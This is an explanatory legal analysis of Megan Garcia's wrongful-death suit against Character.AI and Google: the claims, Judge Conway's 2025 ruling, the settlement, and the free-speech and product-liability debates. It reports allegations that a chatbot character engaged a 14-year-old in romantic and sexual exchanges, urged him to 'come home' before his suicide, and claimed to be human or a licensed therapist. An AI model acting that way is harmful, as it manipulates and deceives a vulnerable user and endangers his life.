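# Criticisms of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI: causation, free speech and platform responsibility

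## What did Garcia claim, and what did the court decide?

Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court on 22 October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III of Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. She argued that Character.AI, an app on which users talk with AI characters, had caused his death, and she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 a judge let most of her claims go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no judge or jury decided whether her account was true.

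Garcia is a lawyer and the mother of three sons, the oldest of whom was Sewell. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to file a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her.

### The app and the allegations

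Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character Technologies in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public about a year later. Users pick a character and exchange messages with it on a screen that resembles a messaging app. A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of human writing to produce text, generates the character's replies. Some characters imitate celebrities or fictional figures. Users can create their own by entering a name and a description, and can also invent personas for themselves, as Sewell did. The basic app is free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription adds faster replies and exclusive content. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for ages twelve and up.

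Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out the facts as Garcia alleged them. Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked with a range of characters, including a teacher and a supposedly licensed therapist, but mostly with imitations of figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of these exchanges were romantic and some were sexual. In one, the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest.

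Garcia alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character, which he felt he had fallen in love with. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the junior varsity basketball team, and later bought the paid subscription. As his mental health and schoolwork declined, his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know he was using Character.AI and blamed social media.

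On 23 February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone, meaning to keep it until the end of the school year. He found it on 28 February (the order misprints the year as 2025) and wrote to the Daenerys character that he loved her and would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, the character urged him to do so. He died shortly afterwards.

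Garcia added in Senate testimony that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to a person who could help, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. She also said that Sewell had written other messages in his last minutes. Her lawyers had reviewed them, but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets. The public version of the last exchange is therefore incomplete, which matters for any argument that relies on its exact wording.

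Some of these allegations have more direct evidence than others. Garcia reproduced transcripts of the conversations in her complaint, and Sewell's journal provides some evidence of his attachment to the character. She inferred from such material that he was addicted, that the app rather than something else drove his decline, and that he believed the character was real. At a trial she would have had to prove these claims, probably with expert witnesses, and the defendants would have answered with their own.

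### The claims

Garcia sued both for herself and on behalf of her son's estate. A complaint of this kind usually offers several legal routes to the same result, since a plaintiff needs only one of them to succeed. The list that Tech Policy Press, a publication that tracks technology lawsuits, gives for the case comes in plain words to this:

- Strict product liability, a maker's liability for harm done by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. Garcia alleged design defects, meaning faults in how the app was built as distinct from what a character says. The app did not confirm users' ages, for example, and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. She also alleged that the defendants had failed to warn of the dangers.
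- Negligence, which is carelessness by someone who owes a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.
- Negligence per se, or negligence that consists in breaking a protective statute. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16.
- Deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to Garcia, many characters insisted when asked that they were real people, and some posed as licensed mental-health professionals.
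- Unjust enrichment, on the ground that the defendants had kept subscription fees and personal data from Sewell that they ought in fairness not to keep.
- Intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim for outrageous conduct that causes someone severe suffering.
- Wrongful death, which compensates survivors for their loss; survivorship, which lets an estate pursue claims that the dead person could have brought; and loss of filial consortium, a parent's claim for the lost companionship of a child.

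Garcia sued Character Technologies because it made and ran the app. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had personally written much of the code and directed the company's conduct, and that Google had supplied technology for the app and knowingly assisted the company. She also sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, but told the court in April 2025 that she wished to drop it from the case.

### What a motion to dismiss tests

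All the defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway heard argument on 28 April 2025.

To apply the test, the judge accepts the facts alleged in the complaint as true and draws every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour. The judge does not have to accept bare legal conclusions, such as "the defendant was negligent". The judge then asks whether the alleged facts make it plausible that the defendant is liable, which is a much lower standard than probable, let alone proved. If they do, the case goes on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendants can ask for judgment again once that evidence is in, and can still win at trial.

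Two passages in Conway's ruling show how low the bar is for a claim to proceed at this stage. Conway let the unjust-enrichment claim against Google stand because Garcia alleged that Google had access to Character.AI's user data, including Sewell's, though she remarked that discovery might prove the allegation untrue. On negligence per se, the question was whether the chats amounted to simulated sexual activity under the Florida statute. Conway wrote that both sides had offered only conclusory statements on that point, and she let the claim proceed. Her decision meant that Character Technologies had failed to show, at the first opportunity, that it could not have broken the statute, and was not a finding that it had.

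### The order of May 2025

Conway signed her order on 20 May 2025, and the court filed it the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) described the ruling as the first of its kind. The outcome was as follows:

- Conway allowed every claim except one to proceed against Character Technologies, the founders and Google. The product-liability claims survived so far as they concerned the app's design.
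- She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, without leave to amend, so Garcia could not rewrite it and try again.
- She released Alphabet, as Garcia had asked.
- She left undecided whether the chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, and let the founders renew their objection that a Florida court had no power over them.

The emotional-distress claim failed for reasons particular to Florida law. A plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally or recklessly engaged in extreme and outrageous conduct that caused the plaintiff severe distress. Florida courts read "outrageous" narrowly. Conway had held in an earlier case that it typically requires offensive physical contact, and a federal appeals court had found that sexually explicit remarks and invitations are not outrageous enough. Sewell interacted with the characters only through his phone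 or another device, so there was no physical contact.

Conway gave a second reason, which would have defeated Garcia's own claim even if the conduct had been outrageous enough. The conduct must be directed at the plaintiff, or at a close relative while the plaintiff is present. Conway cited a Florida case in which parents could not recover for the sexual abuse of their daughter because they had not been present and learned of it only afterward. The chatbot's messages went to Sewell, and Garcia had alleged that his parents did not know the true nature of the app before his death. That allegation supported her complaint that nobody had warned her, since a parent who knows of a product's dangers cannot make that complaint, but it also meant that she did not meet the presence requirement.

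Critics of the suit can fairly call this a defeat for Garcia, though a limited one. Conway held that this claim covers physical offence and eyewitnesses, and that Garcia had alleged neither. She did not say that the chatbot had done Sewell no harm, or that the messages were acceptable.

The founders objected separately that the court lacked personal jurisdiction, meaning power over them as defendants. Garcia conceded that the ordinary Florida rules did not give the court this power. She argued instead that the two men had controlled Character Technologies so completely that it was their "alter ego", and that the court's power over the company therefore extended to them. Conway denied their motions for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the point. Garcia then filed a second amended complaint, dated 1 July 2025. Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies,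 Inc. et al*, shows that one founder asked again in August 2025 to be dismissed from the suit, arguing that he had never done business in Florida. Garcia was still opposing his request in December.

### Settlement and dismissal

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed on the main terms of a settlement but still had to finish the details. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The filings disclosed no terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements, according to the Associated Press (2026). Conway dismissed Garcia's case the same day. She gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI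 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Completing the settlement took much longer. In February 2026, Law360 reported that an Orlando law firm was asking the court for a share of the fees from the pending settlement and had complained that the other lawyers had not kept it informed about the deal. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records on an app maker's website, cites the docket for a notice of voluntary dismissal with prejudice on 15 October 2026, which means that Garcia cannot bring the same claims again. If Moen's date is right, the case ended three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, based on the filing date in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The parties had agreed to the settlement in principle nine months earlier, so the bankruptcy did not prompt it.

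Both sides can read the settlement in their favour. A supporter of Garcia might say that companies with a good defence do not settle with five sets of plaintiffs at once. A critic might answer that companies often settle weak claims to save money or avoid bad publicity, and that a grieving mother makes a formidable witness whatever the law says. Neither reading can be well supported without the terms of the settlement. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. Garcia also conceded nothing in them about the strength of her case.

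The public statements afterwards are not much help either. In September 2025 Garcia had accused the companies of "reckless disregard for the safety of children". In January 2026 the Social Media Victims Law Center, in a statement to Legal Newsline on behalf of the families, praised Character Technologies for "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety and looked forward to working with it. The company had by then announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. The praise may reflect a real change in the product, or it may have been part of the settlement deal, but it is not evidence of what the app did in 2023 and 2024.

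The settlement left the legal questions unresolved. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge denies a motion to dismiss. An appeals court would normally have reviewed Conway's rulings after a final judgment, but the case never reached one. Her order remains the only substantive decision in the case, and it rests on facts that the defendants had not yet had a chance to dispute.

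No court has given a final answer to four criticisms of Garcia's case. The most important to the defendants was that the First Amendment bars the entire suit. Critics also argue that holding chatbot makers liable would deter lawful AI speech, that Garcia never showed that the chatbot caused her son's death, and that his parents bear part of the responsibility.

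## Does the First Amendment protect what the chatbot said?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It can also defeat a private lawsuit, because a court that awards damages for someone's words is using government power to punish speech. Character Technologies argued that Garcia was seeking such damages and that Judge Conway should dismiss all her claims.

### The company's argument

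The company first relied on listeners' rights, meaning the public's First Amendment right to receive speech, as distinct from a speaker's right to express it. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company argued in a reply brief that listeners have a right "to receive speech regardless of its source".

By arguing first from its users' right to receive speech, Character.AI avoided having to say who was speaking. A chatbot has no rights of its own, and if the company had presented itself as the speaker, it would have been claiming sexual messages to a 14-year-old as its own words. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) gives this approach some support. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.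 The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees rather than those of the foreign publishers.

Next, the company had to show that the characters' messages are speech. It called them "pure speech", meaning words rather than conduct that carries a message. It compared them to exchanges with computer-controlled characters in video games and to conversations between people on social media, both of which courts already protect.

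Character.AI then argued in its motion that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that "allegedly caused a minor to commit suicide or homicide". Clay Calvert, who writes on free speech for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, examines the motion and quotes this passage in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. Courthouse News reported that two of the company's examples concerned a song and a game.

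The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* recalls a 1980s suit by parents who said their son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's "Suicide Solution". In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by the parents of 19-year-old John McCollum. The court found that the lyrics did not direct anyone to an imminent act and that the defendants could not reasonably have foreseen the death.

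In *Watters v. TSR*, a Kentucky mother sued the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out the adventures of invented characters, claiming that her son's absorption in it had driven him to suicide. A federal judge held in 1989 that the First Amendment covers such a game even if it only entertains. An appeals court upheld the publisher's victory the next year, but based its decision on Kentucky tort law.

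The California judges thought it important that Osbourne had recorded his song years earlier for anyone who bought the record, and that he was not urging a particular listener to do anything. In Garcia's case, Character.AI generated each Daenerys message for Sewell alone, in reply to what he had just written. A judge could accept both precedents and still doubt that they apply to a chatbot conversation.

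Finally, the company said that the chatbot's words fell under none of the narrow exceptions to the First Amendment, such as incitement and obscenity. Incitement is speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The company had a strong argument there, since courts read that exception narrowly and the published part of the last exchange is about coming home and does not mention death. Obscenity was harder to rule out because some of the messages were sexual.

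### Garcia's replies

Garcia first answered that the company was relying on other people's rights. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's, and that no one in the case claimed the characters' words as their own.

Garcia also argued that the chatbot's words were not speech, because nobody had meant to express anything by them. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next. She called the results "probabilistic computations" and compared the model to a parrot that does not understand what it repeats. She argued that the engineers could not supply the intent either, because they cannot examine many of the functions that produce the output, let alone control them.

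Garcia's position that the chatbot's messages are not the company's expression is in tension with her own complaint. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) quotes her allegation that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character, and her reference to "what they said to Sewell" through the app. FIRE argues that if the company has that much control, the messages carry its expression. Garcia could have reconciled the two positions, because a company can control how risky a chatbot is, through its choice of training data, age limits and filters, without meaning any particular sentence the chatbot produces. But she would then have had to stop saying that the defendants had spoken to her son.

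Garcia's remaining argument was that even protected speech has limits where minors are concerned. She told the Senate in September 2025 that an adult who sent a child the messages Sewell received would be in prison, yet the companies were defending those messages as protected speech. She expected technology companies to keep using the First Amendment "as a shield", and asked Congress to make clear that it is no defence to "child exploitation through AI products".

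The law partly supports Garcia. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let a state ban the sale to minors of sexual material that adults could lawfully buy. That ruling helps her argument about the sexual messages, but her central claim was about a death, and the exchange about coming home was not sexual. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court refused to extend the *Ginsberg* rule to violent video games. Congress can pass rules on chatbots for children, but it could not do quite what she asked, because the courts decide how far the First Amendment reaches.

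On 31 March 2025, students at a University of Colorado law clinic filed an amicus brief supporting Garcia, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. They filed it for the youth organisations Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. Grigic, one of the drafters, summarises it in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The clinic agreed with Garcia that model output lacks human intent. It also argued that because copyright law does not protect works without a human author, the First Amendment should not protect them either.

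The comparison with copyright is weak because copyright rewards authors, so it makes sense for the law to require an author, whereas listeners' rights exist for the audience. People have a First Amendment right to receive plenty of material that nobody can copyright, such as plain facts.

The clinic's last and more modest argument was that how the First Amendment applies depends on facts, and a judge should not decide it before the parties have gathered any. Conway ended up close to this position. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) likewise stressed that the case was too novel to dismiss without discovery.

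### What Conway decided

Conway first considered whether Character Technologies could assert its users' rights as listeners, and held that it could. Litigants cannot usually assert other people's rights, but they may if they have a close relationship with those people and something hinders them from protecting their own interests. Courts apply this test leniently to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher buying age for men than for women. Conway held that Character Technologies was in a similar position.

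Character.AI still had to show that there was speech for its users to receive. In her order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model). They had compared chatbots to protected media without explaining how the two are similar, and she thought that was not enough. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world. Another court had remarked that a game amounting to a digital pinball machine would not qualify.

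Conway then considered expressive intent. The company objected that Garcia had taken this requirement from a test for conduct, such as burning a flag, where a court must ask whether the act communicates anything. Conway agreed that the test came from cases about conduct. But she reasoned that courts use it to decide whether conduct is sufficiently like speech, so speech itself must be expressive, though its message can be unclear or open to interpretation.

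To apply this standard, Conway turned to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social-media companies moderate posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had compared two ways of moderating. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out the company's own expressive choice. If the company instead tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and lets a language model decide what that means, a person may not have made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation "at this stage of the litigation", so she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

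Conway decided only that the defendants had not yet persuaded her, and she could have come to the opposite view after discovery. Many accounts nevertheless treated this as a ruling that chatbots have no First Amendment protection. The law firm Akin called its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), and Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project listed as a takeaway that the First Amendment "does not apply here". *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law-journal article, more accurately describes her refusal as a reflection of the stage of the case rather than a holding.

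Akin's headline is right in one narrow sense, because Conway observed in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with rights under the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 appeals-court decision about a talking cat whose owners exhibited it on the streets of Augusta, Georgia. But the company had never claimed that its chatbots had rights, and FIRE said it knew of no case in which anyone had.

### The objections of Calvert and FIRE

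In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (AEI, 2025), Calvert criticised the ruling. He thought *Brown* had nearly settled the question, since chatbots, like video games, communicate ideas through characters and dialogue. In his view, the user's part in the conversation made no difference, because the Court in *Brown* had compared interactive games to choose-your-own-adventure books. He also found Barrett's opinion irrelevant, because the AI tool she described removes posts that other people have written, whereas Character.AI produces new text.

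His best objection concerns whose rights were at stake. Barrett asked whether a platform had made an editorial choice, which matters when the platform claims its own right to speak. But Conway had just held that Character Technologies was asserting its users' right to listen, and she did not explain why that right should depend on a choice by the company.

Garcia's argument about human speakers suggests a possible answer. The foreign publishers in *Lamont* may have had no constitutional rights, but people wrote the propaganda and meant something by it. *Lamont* therefore did not decide whether there is a right to receive words that nobody meant. Conway's ruling would have been stronger if she had addressed that question directly instead of relying on Barrett.

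FIRE argued that the developers are the human speakers, because they choose the training material and give the model feedback until it produces the kind of output they want. FIRE compared this to *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a parade express something by choosing who marches in it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a similar argument with the Center for Democracy and Technology. EFF's *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) gives the example of a developer who has people reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change.

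That argument works well where a developer has trained a model to take a position. It is less convincing for a message asking Sewell to come home, which no employee chose. FIRE's stronger argument there is that Sewell was helping to write a story. It likened the exchange to *Game of Thrones* fan fiction, or to a conversation with someone impersonating one of its characters. Those comparisons assume that he knew it was fiction, but Garcia alleged that he did not.

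FIRE also objected on procedural grounds to Conway's use of Barrett's opinion. It noted that Barrett wrote only for herself, on a question the case did not raise, and said that the First Amendment implications "might" be different, yet Conway relied on her in a single short paragraph. This criticism is fair and weakens Conway's reasons for doubt, but it does not provide the explanation she had asked the defendants for.

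FIRE's use of other AI cases is more mixed. It cited *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material as a likely violation of the First Amendment, and inferred that AI output must be speech. But the plaintiff in that case was a person who had used AI to make political parody, so the speaker was easy to identify.

### The attempt at an early appeal

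Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. A judge can grant this when an order depends on a debatable question of law and an early answer could shorten the case. Google made its own request, supported by two technology-industry groups, NetChoice (2025) and Chamber of Progress. FIRE argued that whether model output is speech is a pure question of law, and that early rulings on a new technology can influence later decisions for decades.

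FIRE's arguments probably had no effect on the decision. Conway refused four requests to file amicus briefs on the matter because she considered such briefs unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia opposed the appeal. Her side conceded that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts", as Mealey's *Family* (2025) reported, but said answering them would do little to advance the case.

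Conway denied the companies' request for an immediate appeal in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons. The appeals court would have had to examine Garcia's factual allegations, so the appeal did not raise the pure question of law that FIRE described, and the case would go forward even if the companies won the appeal. The second reason contradicts the companies' argument to Conway that the First Amendment barred the whole suit.

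### Speech can still lead to liability

The dispute raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether the chatbot's output is speech, so that the First Amendment applies. The second is whether the company could owe damages even if the output is speech.

Whether a chatbot's output is speech and whether the First Amendment bars a lawsuit over it are separate questions. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements that chatbots made about them. FIRE argued that these suits make no sense unless the output is speech, since only a statement can defame. That is a good reason to call the output speech, but courts award damages for defamation, so calling it speech does not by itself end a lawsuit. EFF accepted that the law can deal with harms from chatbots if it is "appropriately tailored to the harm".

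Even if Conway had called the output speech, then, Garcia's claims would not all have stood or fallen together:

- Her claim about missing age checks did not depend on the content of any message, at least as she framed it.
- The First Amendment does not protect a business that misleads its customers about what it is selling. That would have helped her claim that characters posed as real people, though the company could have replied that they were staying in role. The claim about fake therapists was weaker, because Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed they were licensed.
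- For the sexual messages she could have relied on the narrower protection of such material for minors.
- The suicide precedents would have been most dangerous to the claim that the Daenerys character's words led to the death.

A ruling that the output was not speech would not have won the case for Garcia either. It would only have removed a defence.

For those reasons, the company's claim that the First Amendment bars the suit entirely looks too broad, even if Calvert and FIRE are right that the messages were speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) agrees with them in principle. The think tank urged AI companies to take cases like Sewell's very seriously, but noted that the Supreme Court has repeatedly faced suits over disturbing speech.

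No court appears to have settled the question in 2026. In April, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, let a wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He rejected OpenAI's argument that the suit was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, but his ruling was not about speech.

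Litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University may test the question more directly. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow whose husband died in the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. Conway's order does not bind other judges, so the court can decide the question for itself.

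## Would holding chatbot makers liable suppress lawful speech?

If a court can award damages over a chatbot's messages even when they are speech, chatbot makers have a reason to restrict what their products write. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people or companies hold back lawful speech because they fear liability. The defendants' lawyers warned of such an effect on the whole AI industry, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

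The argument that liability would suppress lawful speech depends on how poorly companies can predict which conversations will end in harm. Someone who writes about coming home to a character may be in danger, or may be writing a love scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter flags 10,000 conversations that mention death, and one of them would lead to a $10 million lawsuit. Each conversation then carries an expected cost of $1,000, while a subscriber pays $9.99 a month. A company that considers only its own costs will block all 10,000, even though 9,999 are harmless. Adults who want to talk about grief or suicide would lose the most, along with people who use the characters to write dark fiction.

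The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959). It struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers at risk of punishment would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. Strict product liability raises the same problem because a maker can be liable however careful it was. But unlike a bookseller, who does not write the books, Character Technologies trained its own model and could test and change it, so it had ways to reduce the danger besides withdrawing the product.

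### Is a chatbot app a product?

Strict product liability covers only products, and Character Technologies argued that its app is a service. Garcia answered that an app can be partly a service and still have many features of a product. The standard that Florida courts follow did not settle the matter, because it gives cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products but does not define the word.

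Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher, partly because the threat of strict liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. The court accepted, however, that aeronautical charts can be products, since pilots use them as tools.

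Conway relied on two Florida cases about apps. In one, a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any idea it conveyed. In the other, the plaintiff objected that the dating app Grindr lacked age-detection tools and showed the nearest users first.

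She reached the same result for Character.AI, holding that it is a product so far as Garcia's claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The Grindr case resembles Garcia's on age checks but carries little authority, because the ruling was a recommendation that the trial judge had not adopted when the parties ended the case. The Lyft case is less similar, since an app can distract a driver whatever its messages say.

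### Where design ends and content begins

Conway classified the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content. The design issues she identified were the missing age checks and reporting tools, the lack of any way to exclude indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms.

One way to test her sorting is to ask whether an engineer could fix the fault without knowing what any message says. Age checks, a reporting button and the animated ellipsis that made a character appear to be typing all pass easily. A content filter is harder to place. Offering users a setting is a design choice, but someone has to decide which words count as indecent, and a court would have to examine those decisions to find the filter inadequate.

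The characters' human mannerisms are the hardest features to classify as either product design or speech. Garcia complained that characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and insisted that they were real people. These habits come from how the company built and trained the model, but they reach the user as words. A novelist who gives a nervous character a stutter is making an expressive choice, and a user writing a story with a chatbot may want to make the same choice.

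Conway's reasoning could also make the distinction meaningless. She accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but wrote that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Almost any complaint about words can be recast as a complaint about design. Parents who object to a violent film, for example, could sue over the streaming service's missing age check instead. To preserve the distinction, a court would have to ask whether the missing feature was itself unreasonable and whether it would have prevented the harm.

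In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, nevertheless accepted this part of the ruling. She thought that by limiting the product claims to matters such as age checks, Conway had avoided the First Amendment defences that media companies usually raise. But she objected to Conway's refusal to call the output speech, pointing out that Conway herself wrote of "expressions" within the app a few pages later. She also rejected the suggestion that a chatbot is not expressive because it gives users what they want, since a superhero film made to give audiences what they want is still speech.

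Conway's restriction, which Bambauer approves of, applied only to product liability. Conway let the negligence claim proceed without any similar limit, so Garcia could still have argued that the company was careless about what its characters wrote. A company worried about lawsuits would have to consider negligence claims too.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the line between app and content "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He regards an app's design as part of its developer's expression and thinks product liability should cover only physical goods. He also faulted Conway for not discussing *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The court thought "addictive"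 was another way of saying the game was engaging.

Goldman is persuasive about products whose main function is to produce words, and about addiction as a defect in itself. But he goes too far in treating every design choice alike, since a chatbot maker can add a reporting button without restricting anyone's conversations. An AEI essay describes Garcia's emphasis on design as an attempt to avoid First Amendment scrutiny, but also explains that a rule can survive that scrutiny if its aim is something other than suppressing speech. The rule must also serve a substantial interest, restrict little more speech than necessary, and leave people other ways to communicate.

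Goldman argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online, at least "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, so his argument no longer holds as a categorical rule. But the Texas law applies only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so the decision does not establish that a state can require age checks on a general chatbot app.

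Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Courts would still have to decide which alleged defects are really complaints about speech.

### Did the company have a duty to protect Sewell?

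To win on negligence, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed a duty of care. Florida law does not ordinarily make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide. The usual exception is for someone who has taken custody and control of the other person, such as a hospital that confines a patient it can watch and restrain.

Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that the company's control over an app aimed at minors was enough to create a duty, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty under the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992). That case arose after a worker's trenching machine struck an underground power cable in an area that the power company had marked as safe. Under *McCain*, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to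 others must take reasonable precautions if they can control the risk.

According to Conway, the defendants created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public, and Garcia made many allegations that they knew of the dangers. This basis for a duty is broad because it does not depend on the user being a child or on the company knowing that a particular user is in trouble. Most companies with a public chatbot know that it can produce harmful messages.

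Bambauer's article *Negligent AI Speech* begins by noting that people have always spoken carelessly and often give each other bad advice or wrong information. That makes a broad duty troubling, because a duty that follows from releasing a source of foreseeable bad advice could reach far beyond cases like Sewell's. It could also discourage companies from studying their own products, because the research would help plaintiffs prove that the risk was foreseeable. Garcia's allegations about what the defendants knew relied partly on warnings by Google's own employees.

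A duty of care does not, however, make a company liable for every death. A company that had checked ages and shown crisis resources could argue to a jury that it had done enough, even if it had not blocked every conversation about death. Negligence should therefore chill less speech than strict liability, as long as companies can predict what juries will consider reasonable. Conway did not have to decide what would have been reasonable in this case, and no jury did because there was no trial.

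### Google and other model suppliers

Garcia sued Google on two grounds, alleging that it had made a component of Character.AI and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. Google denied both allegations. It told the court that it had neither made nor distributed the app and that it was an investor and service provider.

In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and doing so made the product defective. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised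 chips Google supplied through its cloud service from May 2023.

The claim that Google aided the company required actual knowledge of wrongdoing, not just carelessness about warning signs. Garcia relied on Google's experience with LaMDA, a conversational model that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed there. Google refused to release LaMDA publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its researchers feared that people would read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway thought such allegations made it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

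Conway also had to explain how the case differed from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use the platform like everyone else. She wrote that Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers and were tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

Goldman objected that Google might have fixed the problems after 2021, or might have believed that Character Technologies had. Evidence of either could have defeated the claim later. Google's best-known deal with the company is also of limited use to Garcia because it came about five months after Sewell died. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

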